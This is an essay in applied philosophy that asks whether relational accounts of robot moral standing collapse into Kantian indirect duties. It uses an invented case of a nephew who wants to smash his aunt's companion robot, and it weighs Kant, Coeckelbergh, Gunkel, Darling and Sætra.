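# Do relational accounts of robot moral standing reduce to indirect duties?

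## Direct duties, indirect duties and duties owed to a robot

A being has moral standing, also called moral status, when it counts morally, so that others can treat it rightly or wrongly. Nearly everyone grants it to people, most grant it to dogs, and hardly anyone grants it to toasters. There is no such agreement about social robots, which companies build to keep people company and to respond roughly as a pet or a person would. Since about 2010 the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have argued that a robot can come to deserve moral consideration through its relations, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside it. Critics answer that this just renames the old position that people should treat certain things well, but only for the sake of people.

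An invented case illustrates most of the dispute. An elderly woman has a companion robot that greets her in the morning, reminds her to take her tablets and chirps when she strokes it. There is no evidence that it feels anything, though nobody has ruled this out. She is fond of it, but her nephew can't stand it and wants to smash it with a hammer.

Suppose a man shouldn't smash his aunt's robot. If he did, the most obvious victim would be his aunt, since she owns the robot and would miss it. He might also wrong people he has yet to meet, if smashing it makes him rougher with them. Some philosophers would add that he wrongs himself. In all of these answers, the victim is a person rather than the robot. Relational accounts seem to imply that he can wrong the robot itself, but their critics think these accounts cannot support that claim.

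### To whom the nephew owes it

The claim that the robot itself has standing combines the idea that the robot matters for its own sake, not merely as a means to something else, with the idea that the nephew owes it something. These usually go together, but one can hold without the other. A cathedral may be worth preserving for its own sake, yet few people think that a demolition crew wrongs the cathedral. A being has direct standing when it matters for its own sake and others have duties to it.

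The addressee of a duty is whoever the agent owes it to. If a nephew promises his aunt that he will leave a robot alone, she is the addressee. She is entitled to complain if he breaks the promise, and she can release him from it. A neighbour who overheard the promise may disapprove if he breaks it, but cannot release him from it.

That power of release gives a rough test. If the aunt tells her nephew to go ahead and smash the robot, her property and her feelings no longer stand in his way. If smashing it still seems wrong, then either he owes the duty to somebody else or the feeling is left over from the duty she waived. The test is rough partly because adults owe babies a great deal, even though a baby can neither complain nor waive anything and somebody else has to complain for it. A robot could have a script that prints "go ahead, I don't mind", but that output would release the nephew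 from nothing unless there were already someone there who could release him. Duties to oneself also fit the test badly, because a duty that the nephew could cancel whenever he liked would hardly bind him.

The cleanest definitions come from the literature on animals and plants. They are due to Svoboda, in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, and in slightly different words they run:

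- An agent has a **direct duty to** X exactly when the agent morally owes something to X itself.
- An agent has an **indirect duty regarding** X exactly when the agent has a direct duty to some Y, and that duty requires the agent to do something, or to refrain from something, that concerns X.

So every indirect duty derives from a direct duty to someone, and Svoboda allows that this person may be the agent. The nephew's direct duty not to cause his aunt needless grief requires him to leave the robot alone, so he has an indirect duty regarding the robot. Under this definition, an indirect duty can be as strict as the direct duty it derives from. If he absolutely must not cause the grief, and smashing the robot would cause it, then he absolutely must not smash the robot.

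### Kant's dog

The standard example of an indirect duty is a master's duty to keep an old dog. It comes from Kant's *Lectures on Ethics* (1963), a translation of notes that students took at his courses sometime between 1775 and 1781. Kant tells his students that people have no direct duties to animals, because animals are not self-conscious and exist only as means to an end, which is man. But animal behaviour resembles human behaviour, so people can practise their duties to human beings in how they treat animals. A dog that has served its master long and faithfully has acted like a faithful servant. Such service deserves a reward, so the master ought to keep the dog until it dies, and this helps him fulfil his duties to human beings.

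Kant says that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work breaches no duty to the dog, "for the dog cannot judge", but damages the humanity in himself that he ought to show towards mankind. Kant illustrates the danger with William Hogarth's four engravings of 1751, *The Stages of Cruelty*, which progress from a child pinching an animal's tail, to a grown man driving his cart over a child, to murder. He adds that in England butchers and doctors do not sit on juries, because the sight of death has hardened them.

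In a shorter passage that follows, on lifeless objects, Kant no longer appeals to resemblance. He says nobody should destroy a thing that is still of use, because somebody else may want it, and that we need to consider only other people, not the thing itself. It isn't obvious which of the two passages covers the aunt's robot. It chirps and greets, so it behaves more like the dog than like a table. But Kant's argument about animals requires that their acts be analogous to human acts *and* spring from the same principles. A robot's greeting may resemble a human one without springing from the same principles, so anyone who wants to extend the argument to robots has to give up the second requirement or explain why it never mattered.

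In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant explains more fully why duties are not owed to the dog. He argues that having a duty to someone means being constrained by that individual's will, and that only persons have wills of the required kind, so an agent can have duties only to persons. Broadie and Pybus, in *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, conclude that on Kant's premises one may use anything that is not a person merely as a means, and that anyone who wants to protect animals within his system has to base that protection on duties to persons.

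According to Kant, people who think they owe something to a dog itself misunderstand their own duty. *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014) points out that he marks the difference with German prepositions, writing of duties *gegen* (towards) persons but only of duties *in Ansehung von* (with regard to) animals. Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, describes the error as a confusion between the object of a duty and the source of its authority. Because the duty is about the dog, people can easily come to think that the dog imposes it.

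In the passages that Svoboda quotes, Kant condemns the wanton destruction of beautiful crystals and plants because it weakens a person's disposition to love something without wanting to use it. He says that violent treatment of animals conflicts "far more intimately" with a person's duty to himself, because it dulls the feeling he shares with them when they suffer, and that feeling serves morality between people. He also counts gratitude to an old horse or dog, as if it were a member of the household, among these indirect duties. Crystals have no inner life, so a robot would not fall outside this part of Kant's view just because it lacked one, although his examples are all natural rather than manufactured.

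### Spillover and the duty to oneself

Two arguments run through these texts, and they give different answers to the question about the nephew.

The spillover argument is that cruelty to animals makes people crueller to other people. The duty it supports is owed to those other people, and the argument works only if cruelty does have this effect. If the nephew could smash the robot and remain as gentle with everyone as before, or if he were about to spend the rest of his life alone on an island, the argument would give him no reason to stop.

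The other argument holds that cruelty breaches a duty that a person has to himself. On this view the nephew does wrong even on the island. Camenzind assigns the spillover argument to the *Lectures* and the duty to oneself to *The Metaphysics of Morals*, and concludes that the familiar complaint about Kant's dubious psychology affects only the *Lectures*. (He also warns against leaning on the wording of the *Lectures*, which Kant never authorised, though he finds that the surviving notes on animals agree closely.)

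That division is slightly too simple. The duty-to-oneself argument in the later book still depends on a psychological claim, that cruelty *dulls* a feeling. Unlike the spillover argument, it does not also depend on the claim that this dulling leads people to mistreat others.

Svoboda makes a different objection, that spillover alone doesn't establish a duty. He borrows Kant's example of a benefactor who is cold by temperament and helps others only because he ought to. This man has little sympathy to lose, yet he fulfils his duties to people. If that is possible, dulled sympathy makes those duties harder to fulfil but doesn't make anyone breach them, and "don't be cruel to animals" is only sound advice. Svoboda instead bases the prohibition on a direct duty to oneself to cultivate moral virtues. Acts that erode those virtues are inconsistent with that duty and so impermissible. He argues that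 knowingly causing unnecessary harm to an organism is such an act. Harm is unnecessary, on his account, if the end is trivial or if a reasonable and less harmful means would have achieved it.

His principle does not directly apply to the robot in the aunt's living room. The robot is not an organism, and if it has no inner life, it is unclear whether the nephew can harm it in any sense beyond breaking it. A Kantian would have to argue that hammering something that *looks* hurt weakens the same virtue as hurting something. This is plausible for a man who half believes the robot is in pain, but less so for a technician who crushes fifty returned units in a morning.

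Critics of indirect duties often raise what Svoboda calls the wrong reasons objection. The reason not to burn a cat is surely what happens to the cat, and a theory that appeals to the burner's character or his future victims leaves that reason out. The objection is powerful because everyone is confident that the cat suffers, but nobody has that confidence about a robot. If the robot feels no pain, an indirect account may leave nothing out, which makes it a much stronger rival to relational accounts of robots than it was to direct accounts of animals.

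### Darling's robots

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, extended the argument to machines. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), she observed that people project emotions onto robots that interact with them socially, and asked whether this could lead to limited legal protection for robotic companions, modelled on animal abuse laws. Selinger notes in *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots* that basic lifelike features are enough for people to become attached.

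Darling gives two arguments for protecting robots, each for the sake of different people. A passage by Darling in Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) assumes that society wants to protect animals because people are attached to them, regardless of what the animals are capable of. If so, it is hard to refuse the same protection to robots that people are attached to. In the invented case, this is a reason to protect the robot for the aunt's sake. Coghlan, Vetere and colleagues (2019) describe how Darling also took Kant's claim that cruelty to animals promotes cruelty to people and argued for a similar link between cruelty to social robots and cruelty to people. This is a reason to protect the robot for the sake of whoever the nephew meets next. Neither argument implies that the robot itself is owed a duty. Legal protection wouldn't imply it either, since the law protects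 listed buildings and nobody supposes that the building is the injured party.

The Kantian part needs a causal link from how people treat robots to how they treat others, and Coghlan and colleagues call the idea of such a link controversial and underexplored. They quote the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which already calls for new technologies not to encourage cruelty towards robots that look and act like people or animals. Darling told the MIT Alumni Association about a Media Lab study in which people with low empathic concern for others treated a robot differently from people with high empathic concern, so a robot can serve as a gauge of human empathy. Kant claims, within a few lines, that we can judge a man's heart by how he treats animals and that a man who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people. The Media Lab result supports the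 robot version of the first claim. Spillover needs the second, which the study doesn't establish, because the same link between empathy and behaviour would appear even if treating robots badly changed nobody.

### Standing from properties, from character and from relations

Kant excluded the dog because of something it lacks. Much of moral philosophy settles standing in this way, by looking at what an entity is like in itself, and Coeckelbergh named the procedure the "properties approach" in *Growing Moral Relations* (2012). Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, lay it out as an inference in three steps:

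1. Anything that has a certain property, P, thereby has a certain moral status, S.
2. The entity in question, E, has P.
3. So E has S.

If P is sentience and E is a dog, it follows that the dog has the standing that Kant denied it. If E is instead the aunt's robot, we can't establish the second step, because nobody knows that the robot is sentient.

However, being unable to complete the inference doesn't show that the robot lacks standing. The first step makes P only *sufficient* for standing. To show that the robot has none, one needs the stronger premises that P is *necessary* and that the robot lacks it. Kant accepted a necessary condition, because he held that only a will can bind anyone. Many people who dismiss robots out of hand also rely on one, often without defending it. If P is sufficient but not necessary, something else might also be sufficient, possibly something that isn't an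 inner property.

Under the stronger premises, every case falls under either the properties approach or indirect duties. We owe direct duties to anything that has the relevant property, and we have a duty to protect other things only for someone else's sake. If the robot lacks the property, the nephew's use of the hammer raises questions only about his aunt, his future acquaintances and himself.

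Virtue ethicists would judge the nephew by the character he shows when he smashes the robot with the hammer. Smashing it might be cruel or callous, and bad for that reason, even if it hurts no one and leads to nothing worse.

Relational accounts hold that moral standing arises in how people and other beings meet and live with one another, so nobody can determine it by inspecting a robot's internal workings. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh therefore make a robot's standing depend on its relation to us and on how we decide to respond to it.

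### What "collapse" would mean

Critics focus on the phrase "in relation to us". In *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, Sætra (2021) argues that giving robots standing because of how humans relate to them puts humans back at the centre rather than leaving human chauvinism behind. If he is right, a relationalist who says that the nephew wrongs the robot may only be saying that the nephew wrongs his aunt.

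The relational account reduces to an indirect-duty account only if the two agree on three things. The first is the ground of the duty, meaning the facts that make the smashing wrong. They share a ground if the aunt's affection is all that makes it wrong on both accounts. The second is the beneficiary, the one whose good the duty serves. The third is the verdicts. Both accounts must permit and forbid the same acts in every case, not just in the easy cases where a fond owner is upset.

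Agreement on verdicts alone would not show that relational accounts reduce to indirect duties, as the debate about animals illustrates. Camenzind discusses the Kantian Matthew Altman, who examined meat-eating, hunting and animal experiments and concluded that Kant's indirect duties do not contradict the theories of animal rights and animal welfare. Camenzind replies that the verdicts do diverge, since Kant permits painless slaughter and the rights theorist Tom Regan does not. More importantly, he argues that the theories would differ even where their verdicts matched, because Kant's theory gives the animal's interests no weight. Likewise, a relational account could forbid everything that an indirect account forbids and still be a separate theory, provided that it gives the robot's own good some weight or finds the wrong in some fact other than what the robot means to people. That condition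 is hard to meet for a machine that may have no good of its own. The verdicts are easier to check, for example by asking whether the nephew may use his hammer on the robot if the aunt has died with no heirs and it is still switched on in the empty flat.

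## How relational accounts say a robot comes to matter

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel agree that moral standing arises in relations, but they have given several accounts of how. Coeckelbergh first derived it from the way a robot appears to the people who live with it, then studied the language and customs that shape that appearance, and later turned to the public acts by which people declare that something matters. Gunkel starts from the encounter with the robot, before anyone has a view about what it is. Some of these accounts explain how people come to treat a robot as mattering. Others try to show that people ought to treat it that way, and only these could give someone a reason not to smash a robot.

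### Features as they appear

In 2010 Coeckelbergh criticized both kinds of argument then available. In direct arguments, a thing's moral standing depends on its own features. Tom Regan gives rights to animals that have beliefs, wants and a welfare of their own, and the utilitarian Peter Singer counts the interests of any creature that can suffer. Either view would cover a robot with the right features, but present robots seem to lack them, so neither helps someone who wants to protect the aunt's robot today. Coeckelbergh added that philosophers disagree about which feature matters, that nobody can prove its presence in a given machine, and that some of the proposed tests would exclude infants.

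Indirect arguments focus on the subject, the person who does the considering. On these arguments, the nephew should spare the robot because compassion belongs to a good human life, or because his aunt owns or values the robot. Coeckelbergh objected that an appeal to compassion doesn't settle which things deserve it, and that its defenders will end up relying on a theory of what humans and other things are like. He also thought that concern for something shouldn't rest wholly on the good of the person who feels that concern. Otherwise, someone who got all the practice in compassion that a good life requires from one pet would have no reason to be kind to anything else.

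He proposes a third option, which places moral significance in the relation between subject and object. He draws on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies things as people experience them, for the idea that we know objects only as they appear to us. So the features that count are apparent ones. The aunt's robot seems pleased when she comes into the kitchen, and on this account nobody has to prove that it *is* pleased. How it seems to her depends on their history together and on a wider social setting in which companies sell such machines as companions and neighbours ask after them.

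Coeckelbergh concludes that the robot gets some consideration, weaker than human rights, and that people have some obligations towards it in that setting. He thinks nobody can list these obligations in advance, without looking at the relation. An identical robot in a warehouse might therefore have no standing. This makes "do robots have rights?" a poor question, because it doesn't distinguish between the two robots. He would treat animals the same way, comparing how people relate to pigs in meat production with how they relate to pets before asking what kind of animal a pig is.

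However, this is a third option only about the *ground* of a duty. On Svoboda's definitions the nephew owes a duty either to the robot or to somebody else, and a relational ground is compatible with both. At least some of a mother's duties to her son arise from her relation to him, and she owes them to him. If the aunt treasures her late husband's watch, that is also a relation, and it also gives the nephew a reason to keep his hammer away, but he owes this to his aunt. So a relationalist has to explain why the robot is like the son rather than the watch, and the claim that standing arises in relations doesn't explain it. (In 2020 Coeckelbergh himself defended an indirect argument for giving robots standing.)

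Coeckelbergh's 2010 argument was meant to justify giving robots some consideration, not only to explain why people give it. But he offered no rule for deriving an obligation from how a robot appears to someone. The robot appears to the aunt as a companion and to her nephew as a noisy appliance, and the argument doesn't determine whose experience should guide the nephew. Coeckelbergh says we can and must evaluate such differences critically. He even allows that opponents of robot rights could use his approach, if they too argue from social relations.

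### The conditions behind an appearance

In *Growing Moral Relations*, Coeckelbergh asked what makes a thing appear to have moral status. Gunkel (2013), reviewing the book in *Mark Coeckelbergh*, calls this approach relational, phenomenological and "transcendental". He uses "transcendental" in Kant's sense, for an inquiry into what must already be in place for something to be possible.

Coeckelbergh took this step back because, if relations merely replaced properties, a philosopher could infer a robot's standing from its relations as others had from its circuits. The old doubts would then return, because nobody could be sure which relations count, and people might not experience the robot as the theory says they should. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) warns that "relations" would become one more abstraction. He therefore concentrates on the relation between the person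 who ascribes standing and the thing that receives it, and on what shapes that relation.

Language shapes it, because the aunt says "he" and "my companion" where her nephew says "it" and "the machine". Other people shape it too, since a carer can encourage her attachment or make her feel silly about it. Technology determines what sort of robot she can meet, and Coeckelbergh adds religion, physical surroundings and history. These conditions make some answers seem natural and others absurd before anyone asks whether the robot has moral standing.

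Coeckelbergh uses this account to explain a gap between what people believe and what they do. Elderly people who use Paro, a care robot in the shape of a baby seal, stroke it and talk to it as they would to a pet or a baby, and take care that it doesn't fall. They usually know that it is a robot. The standard explanation is that their behaviour is a mistake. Coeckelbergh instead traces the gap to modern culture, which divides the world into people and things and leaves little room for an experience of something in between. On his view, seeing the robot as a mere machine is one way of seeing it among several and has no automatic priority, although he accepts that some ways are better than others.

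He also claims that this removes the problem of knowing what the robot is like inside, because the aunt already has a relation to it and so already knows it, mostly in ways she couldn't put into words. She does know many things this way, such as when it will chirp and how it likes (or seems to like) to be held. But this knowledge doesn't settle whether the nephew would wrong anyone by hitting it with a hammer. Farmers and scientists have lived and worked closely with animals for centuries and still disagreed about what those animals feel.

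Very little follows for the nephew. Coeckelbergh says that when an elderly person is already attached to her Paro, we need to discuss that relation rather than the robot's standing. He says he makes no claim about the moral status of intelligent robots, and he doubts that relations with robots will ever support the kind of ethical demand that people make on one another. His normative claims concern how philosophers should proceed. He thinks that they should listen to people who live with robots, and that defining a being in isolation from its relations already does it a kind of violence.

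A Kantian could accept nearly all of the description. He could agree that pronouns, carers and product design led the aunt to see the robot as a companion, and still hold that the nephew has duties only to her, to other people and to himself. So if this version is only a description, it neither reduces to an indirect-duty account nor competes with one.

### Declaring that a robot matters

Coeckelbergh wrote in 2013 that moral standing "can neither be declared nor decided", and that the boundaries of the moral community have to grow. Ten years later he argued that people create moral status partly by declaring it. He drew on J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some utterances are actions rather than reports, as when an officiant marries a couple by pronouncing them married. John Searle generalised the idea as "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper, for example, counts as money because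 people collectively accept that it does. Coeckelbergh also drew on Judith Butler, who argued that people produce gender by continually performing it. He took from her the point that a status lasts only if people keep re-enacting it, by gestures as well as words.

Suppose that the aunt introduces her robot to every visitor by name, her carers say goodnight to it, and her housing association adopts a rule counting companion robots as members of the household. On the performative view, these acts may together give the robot a moral status in that building, even though nobody has reported a fact about its internal workings. The nephew couldn't cancel that status by disagreeing, just as he couldn't make his aunt's banknotes worthless by deciding that they were only paper.

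This softens the conflict with what Coeckelbergh wrote in 2013, since a single announcement wouldn't be enough, and a status that depends on years of repetition and agreement does in a sense grow. Some conflict remains, because declarations now have a role that he had denied they could have.

Whether the view describes or prescribes depends on which of two versions one accepts. On the weak version, speech and other acts create moral status as a social fact, but whether the robot really deserves that status remains open. On the strong version, moral status just is what such acts establish, so there is no further question of whether the robot deserves it. Coeckelbergh doubts that the weak version is stable, since anyone who insists that a being *really* has rights is also trying to get other people to respect those rights. He accepts that the strong version makes moral status relative to a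 society, though not to each individual's opinion. On that version, the aunt's robot would have no moral status in a society that firmly established robots as appliances, however fond of it she was.

*Is moral status done with words?* (2024) argues that individual declarations of moral status will probably fail because they don't conform to the established conventions of moral talk. An officiant has a recognised power to marry people, but the aunt has no comparable power to admit a robot to the moral community. People who hear her say "he matters" will normally take her to be making a claim, and may ask her why.

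What people declared would determine who or what the duty is owed to. Listing a building for protection doesn't mean that people owe the building anything, but the law does let people owe things to companies, so a society could perhaps declare that people owe something to a robot itself. That would give the robot one part of direct standing. It is less clear that a declaration could also make the robot matter for its own sake, which is the other part, since a banknote's status benefits the people who use the money, not the banknote.

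### Gunkel and the face of the other

Gunkel takes his main idea from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics comes before ontology, the study of what things are. When I meet another being, it makes a demand on me before I have worked out what kind of thing it is. Levinas calls this demand the "face" of the other. On this view, the meeting itself determines who must respond and who calls for a response, and neither being has a known status beforehand.

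Levinas reserved all this for human beings. Gunkel's review of Coeckelbergh criticises Levinas for this because his humanism excludes animals and machines. In *The Machine Question* (2012) Gunkel drops the restriction and infers that "anything might take on a face". For example, when the nephew raises his hammer, the robot might turn towards him and chirp, and he might hesitate. A defender of the properties approach would ask whether he has any evidence that the robot can suffer. For Gunkel, the hesitation may already be a response to a demand, and the question about evidence arises too late to be the basis for that response.

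This version is the furthest from an indirect-duty account. If the robot does face the nephew, the demand comes from the robot, and it is natural to say that he owes his response to the robot, without any reference to his aunt. But "might" leaves a lot open. The hammer is also something, so presumably it could take on a face too. Gunkel offers no test for when a thing has a face. He has a reason not to, since a test would decide in advance who counts, and he objects to the properties approach for doing that. As a result, a nephew who sees no face in the robot can't find out whether he has missed one.

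Coeckelbergh shares some of this caution. He declines to claim that we should regard robots as others, and says that whether they appear as others is what is in dispute. He also thinks Levinas focuses too much on the meeting between "I" and "you", which language and culture have already influenced. Niklas Toivakainen, who also works from Levinas, is harsher. He argues in *Machines and the face of ethics* that Gunkel distorts our understanding of our relation to artefacts rather than clarifying it.

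Gunkel is more willing than Coeckelbergh to say what people ought to do. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines* (2014), Gunkel asks whether intelligent machines should have moral standing and answers "in the affirmative", arguing that we can no longer exclude them from moral consideration and perhaps never could. This may mean only that nobody may rule machines out in advance, in which case the nephew must take the question seriously but need not spare the robot. Or it may mean that the robot already has a claim on him, but openness to anything that might have a face doesn't establish that.

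Gunkel's book *Robot Rights* (2018) separates the question of whether robots *can* have rights from the question of whether they *should*. Leonardo's *Review of Robot Rights* explains that this yields four positions, including that robots can have rights but shouldn't, and that they can't but should. In *The Other Question* (2019), a set of slides on the same theme, Gunkel promises "a serious philosophical case for the rights of robots", but after presenting the four positions, he proposes to challenge the rules of the debate.

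Part of that challenge concerns the division between persons and things. In *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), Gunkel declines to class robots as either mere things or persons, and argues for rebuilding the whole scheme of categories. Kant's account of indirect duties depends on that division, so if it fails, so does his reason for excluding the robot. But the nephew can still ask whether he would wrong the robot, whatever category a revised scheme puts it in.

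Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also report that Gunkel gives a different ground in his recent books, namely that the roles robots play in human society can and should determine their moral and legal standing. This is plainly a prescription, but a social role is different from a face. The robot in the dead aunt's flat may have lost its role because it no longer keeps anyone company, but it could still turn and chirp at whoever opens the door.

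### Response first, properties afterwards

All the versions reverse the order of the properties approach, which goes from what a thing is to how we ought to treat it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that people first respond to something as mattering and afterwards "find" in it the properties that seem to justify the response. They borrow their terms from David Hume, who asked how writers get from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be. Relationalists, they say, derive the "is" from a prior "ought". Since responding kindly to a robot doesn't give it feelings, the "is" here means people's belief that it has them.

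This is plausible as psychology in many cases. A woman who pulls a screaming dog out of a burning shed doesn't first consider whether dogs are sentient. But if the dog turns out to be a toy with a recorded scream, she'll probably conclude that there was nothing to rescue, even though she responded as immediately as she would have to a real dog. The order in which people respond and reason doesn't determine what makes the response right.

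Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would reply that her second thought isn't neutral either. She has no access to the dog or the toy as it is in itself, and she relies on a distinction between animals and toys that her society drew long before the fire. They conclude that the properties approach is a disguised form of relationalism. They are right that nobody judges from outside every relation, but that doesn't show she was wrong to change her mind. A relational account meant to guide action must include a way to tell when people should change their minds.

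The need is greater for robots than for dogs. *Dangerous liaisons*, an article on social AI and relational accounts of human moral status, points out that people's moral responses are often mistaken and that developers design social AI to evoke them. The company that built the aunt's robot presumably chose the chirp because customers would like it. The article therefore calls for normative grounds beyond how an interaction appears.

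### The claim to avoid anthropocentric bias

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh nevertheless count avoiding anthropocentric bias among the strengths of their approach. Philosophers have tended to favour properties that humans have, such as rationality, and people have used these properties to exclude animals, ecosystems and some human groups. If standing depends on relations instead, a being doesn't need to resemble us to count, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that humans need not be "the moral reference point". Other relationalists have since drawn on ecology, enactive theories of mind and African thought to include a wider range of relations.

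The claim is sound if the bias is the view that only humans count. On a relational account, the aunt's robot can have standing without being human or having anything like a human mind. But the relation that counts is still a relation to us, and in all of Coeckelbergh's versions human experience, language or agreement helps produce it. The demand starts with the robot only in the Levinasian version, and even there Gunkel and Coeckelbergh describe our response both as something the other has already obliged us to give and as something we decide.

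## The argument that human perception decides everything

On Coeckelbergh's and Gunkel's accounts, the aunt's robot counts because of how she and other people respond to it. Critics argue that if human responses settle whether the robot counts, it counts only as long as that suits human beings, and the nephew's duty to spare it is really a duty to them.

Sætra supplies most of this argument. With the missing steps written in, it runs:

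1. On relational accounts, a robot has moral standing only because of how human beings perceive it and treat it.
2. So what happens in the robot makes no difference to its standing.
3. If a thing has standing only because of how human beings perceive and treat it, then it counts for their sake and not for its own.
4. If a robot counts only for the sake of human beings, then people owe every duty concerning it to human beings.
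5. So on relational accounts there are only indirect duties regarding robots.

Sætra doesn't go as far as the last two steps, because he is asking whether relationalism is anthropocentric, not to whom the nephew owes anything. But he comes close to step 3. He denies that Gunkel's use of Levinas achieves "a true recognition of the other for their own sake", and his reason is that human perceptions and experience still determine the other's value. (He has two further objections, that the robot's properties return through the relation and that absurd candidates would gain standing.)

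### Whether anything in the robot matters

The first two steps describe relational accounts fairly well. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write that, in Coeckelbergh's version, moral standing "depends on human subjectivity in important ways". They also say that a nonhuman's interactions with humans "and other beings" could give rise to duties, so the word "only" in step 1 may be slightly too strong. But they don't say what would follow if a robot's only companion were a cat.

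Sætra adds that these relations are hardly relations at all, because relationalists consider how people perceive and treat the robot and ignore what happens in it. He contrasts this with care ethics and relational work on animals, where a relationship has to be mutual to matter morally. The aunt's cat comes to her when she sits down, keeps away when she is cross, and would pine or go hungry if she left, and all of this is part of their relationship. Relationalists don't require anything similar of the robot.

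Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would dispute this, since they say their approach replaces one-way imposition with "mutual recognition". The robot recognises the aunt in one sense, because its software matches her face to a stored image. If they mean more than that, somebody would have to find out what goes on in the robot when it sees her, and they think moral standing should not wait for that inquiry.

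A one-sided relation can still support a duty to the party who can't respond. A man who visits his brother in a coma gets nothing back, but he owes it to his brother to visit. A critic will answer that the brother had wishes and has a life that can go better or worse. That seems right, and it suggests that the problem is whether the robot has a good, rather than the lack of mutuality. A duty that serves the robot's good requires it to have one, and a relationalist who sets aside everything inside the robot makes it hard to say what that good would be.

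### Ethical and axiological anthropocentrism

The word "anthropocentrism" covers several views, and Sætra takes two of them from environmental ethics.

**Ethical anthropocentrism** is the view that human beings count morally and most other things don't. In its strict form, only humans count; in looser forms, some other beings count a little. Sætra's example is computer scientist Joanna Bryson's 2010 claim that robots should be slaves. On this view, robots can be useful to people but have no moral worth.

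**Axiological anthropocentrism** is the view that other things have whatever value human beings find in them or give them (axiology is the study of value). It allows many more beings to have moral standing, because people may find value in dogs, rivers and robots, or in granting them standing.

Sætra concludes that relationalists have moved from ethical to axiological anthropocentrism. He credits them with getting past human chauvinism, because they don't rank human beings above everything else. But human beings remain the only cause of everyone else's standing, and he calls the result "neo-anthropocentrism".

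In his account of the axiological kind, Sætra treats two ideas as one: that human beings assign value to other things, and that they do so for human purposes. He summarizes both as "For us, by us." But the first can be true without the second. If the aunt values her robot, a human being is certainly assigning the value, but it takes a further argument to show that she assigns it for a human purpose.

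Sætra concludes that relationalism is new in dropping all explicit reference to human superiority or to "human instrumental value as the basis of moral valuation". In other words, relationalists don't say that a robot counts morally because it is useful to people. If he is right, he has established that moral standing is decided by us, but he has all but granted that relationalists don't claim it is decided for our sake. Reducing relational accounts to indirect duties requires that second claim.

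### Judge and jury

Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, makes a similar charge by turning one of Gunkel's own complaints against relationalists. In *The Machine Question*, Gunkel objected that humans had set the requirements for personhood and then served as "both judge and jury" on who met them. Barrow argues that relationalists have dropped the requirements and consider each being case by case, with no criterion fixed beforehand, but that the judge is still always human. The aunt reflects on whether her relationship with the robot is enough to give it moral standing. She also has power over the relationship itself, because she decided whether to let the robot into her home.

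Coeckelbergh had already noticed the tension. In a review of Gunkel's book that Barrow quotes, he observed that Gunkel wants to avoid anthropocentric domination and yet "thinks that it is up to us to decide".

Barrow concludes that Gunkel's account gives human beings preferential treatment, but this doesn't follow from the fact that the judge is human. A decent vet decides case by case whether to put a dog to sleep, and she decides for the dog's sake even though the dog has no say. She can do this because she has evidence of the dog's pain and prospects. A judge who has set aside all evidence about what goes on in the robot has little to go by except her own reaction and other people's, so she could easily favour human beings without meaning to. Barrow has therefore identified a real risk of bias, though he hasn't shown that every verdict will be biased.

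### Gunkel's complaint against Darling

The critics' best textual evidence is a 2018 passage by Gunkel about Kate Darling, which Sætra quotes. Gunkel complained that in Darling's proposal to protect social robots, "what ultimately matters is how 'we' see things", and that her proposal is therefore thoroughly anthropocentric and "instrumentalizes others". Seven years later, he and Coeckelbergh used nearly the same words to describe their own view of AI systems and robots: "What ultimately matters is how we interact with these technologies and perceive them."

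In context, the sentences have different purposes. Darling was arguing that robots should be protected because people become attached to them and because cruelty to them affects people. Her proposal protects robots as a means to human welfare, so Gunkel had good reason to say that it instrumentalizes them. The sentence in the 2025 chapter is part of a disagreement with the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who bases the moral status of AI on its capacity for sentience, or on a high enough probability that it has that capacity. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that status comes from an artefact's place in social life and from people's responsibilities towards it, but they don't say there whose good that status serves.

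The context doesn't clear them completely, though. In the words that Sætra quotes, Gunkel's reason for concluding that Darling's proposal instrumentalizes others is that everything depends on how we see things, not that she has certain aims. This inference is step 3 of the argument against relationalism. If it is good, it also applies to the 2025 chapter. Otherwise, Gunkel can still fault Darling, but only for protecting robots for people's sake, not for making human perception decisive.

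The next sentence in the 2025 chapter makes matters slightly worse. It reports that Gunkel has criticised people who refuse in advance to consider that machines might have moral status, "or that we might need them to have" it. If people grant the robot standing because they need it to have standing, then human need is part of the justification. This is a passing remark and can't support much, but it is where the chapter comes closest to "for us".

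### Source, ground and beneficiary

The inference is easier to assess if we separate the source (whoever does the valuing) from the ground of a thing's standing (the facts that fix it) and the beneficiary (whose good the duty serves).

Suppose the aunt also keeps a dog and leaves money in her will to feed it. The source is the aunt, who cared what became of the dog. The ground is that she made the will and the dog has survived her. The beneficiary is the dog. It would be theft for an executor to keep the money on the theory that an arrangement made by a human must be for the good of humans.

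Environmental philosophers have argued over this for decades, because many of them want to say that a species or a forest matters for its own sake but also doubt that there is any value in a world without valuers. In *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, Callicott describes how Edwin Pister, a fishery biologist in California, fought to save the Devil's Hole pupfish from companies that were pumping out its groundwater. Pister's side won in the United States Supreme Court. His colleagues kept asking what good the fish was, and he eventually took to answering, "What good are you?" The fish is the size of a thumb, too small for anyone to catch for sport or food. It can live in water several times saltier than the sea, so studying its kidney might help doctors, but that wasn't why Pister cared.

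Callicott thinks the fish had no value until someone valued it. Just as nothing would be desirable if nobody desired anything, he argues, nothing would be valuable if nobody valued anything. But people can value a thing either as a means, as they value a shovel for digging, or as an end, for its own sake. Pister valued the pupfish for its own sake, so on Callicott's theory it had intrinsic value, with a human source. KBJ (2008), in *J. Baird Callicott on Value*, a short note on an animal ethics blog, makes the general point that people often confuse the question of whether value exists apart from subjects with the question of whether something has value as an end or only as a means.

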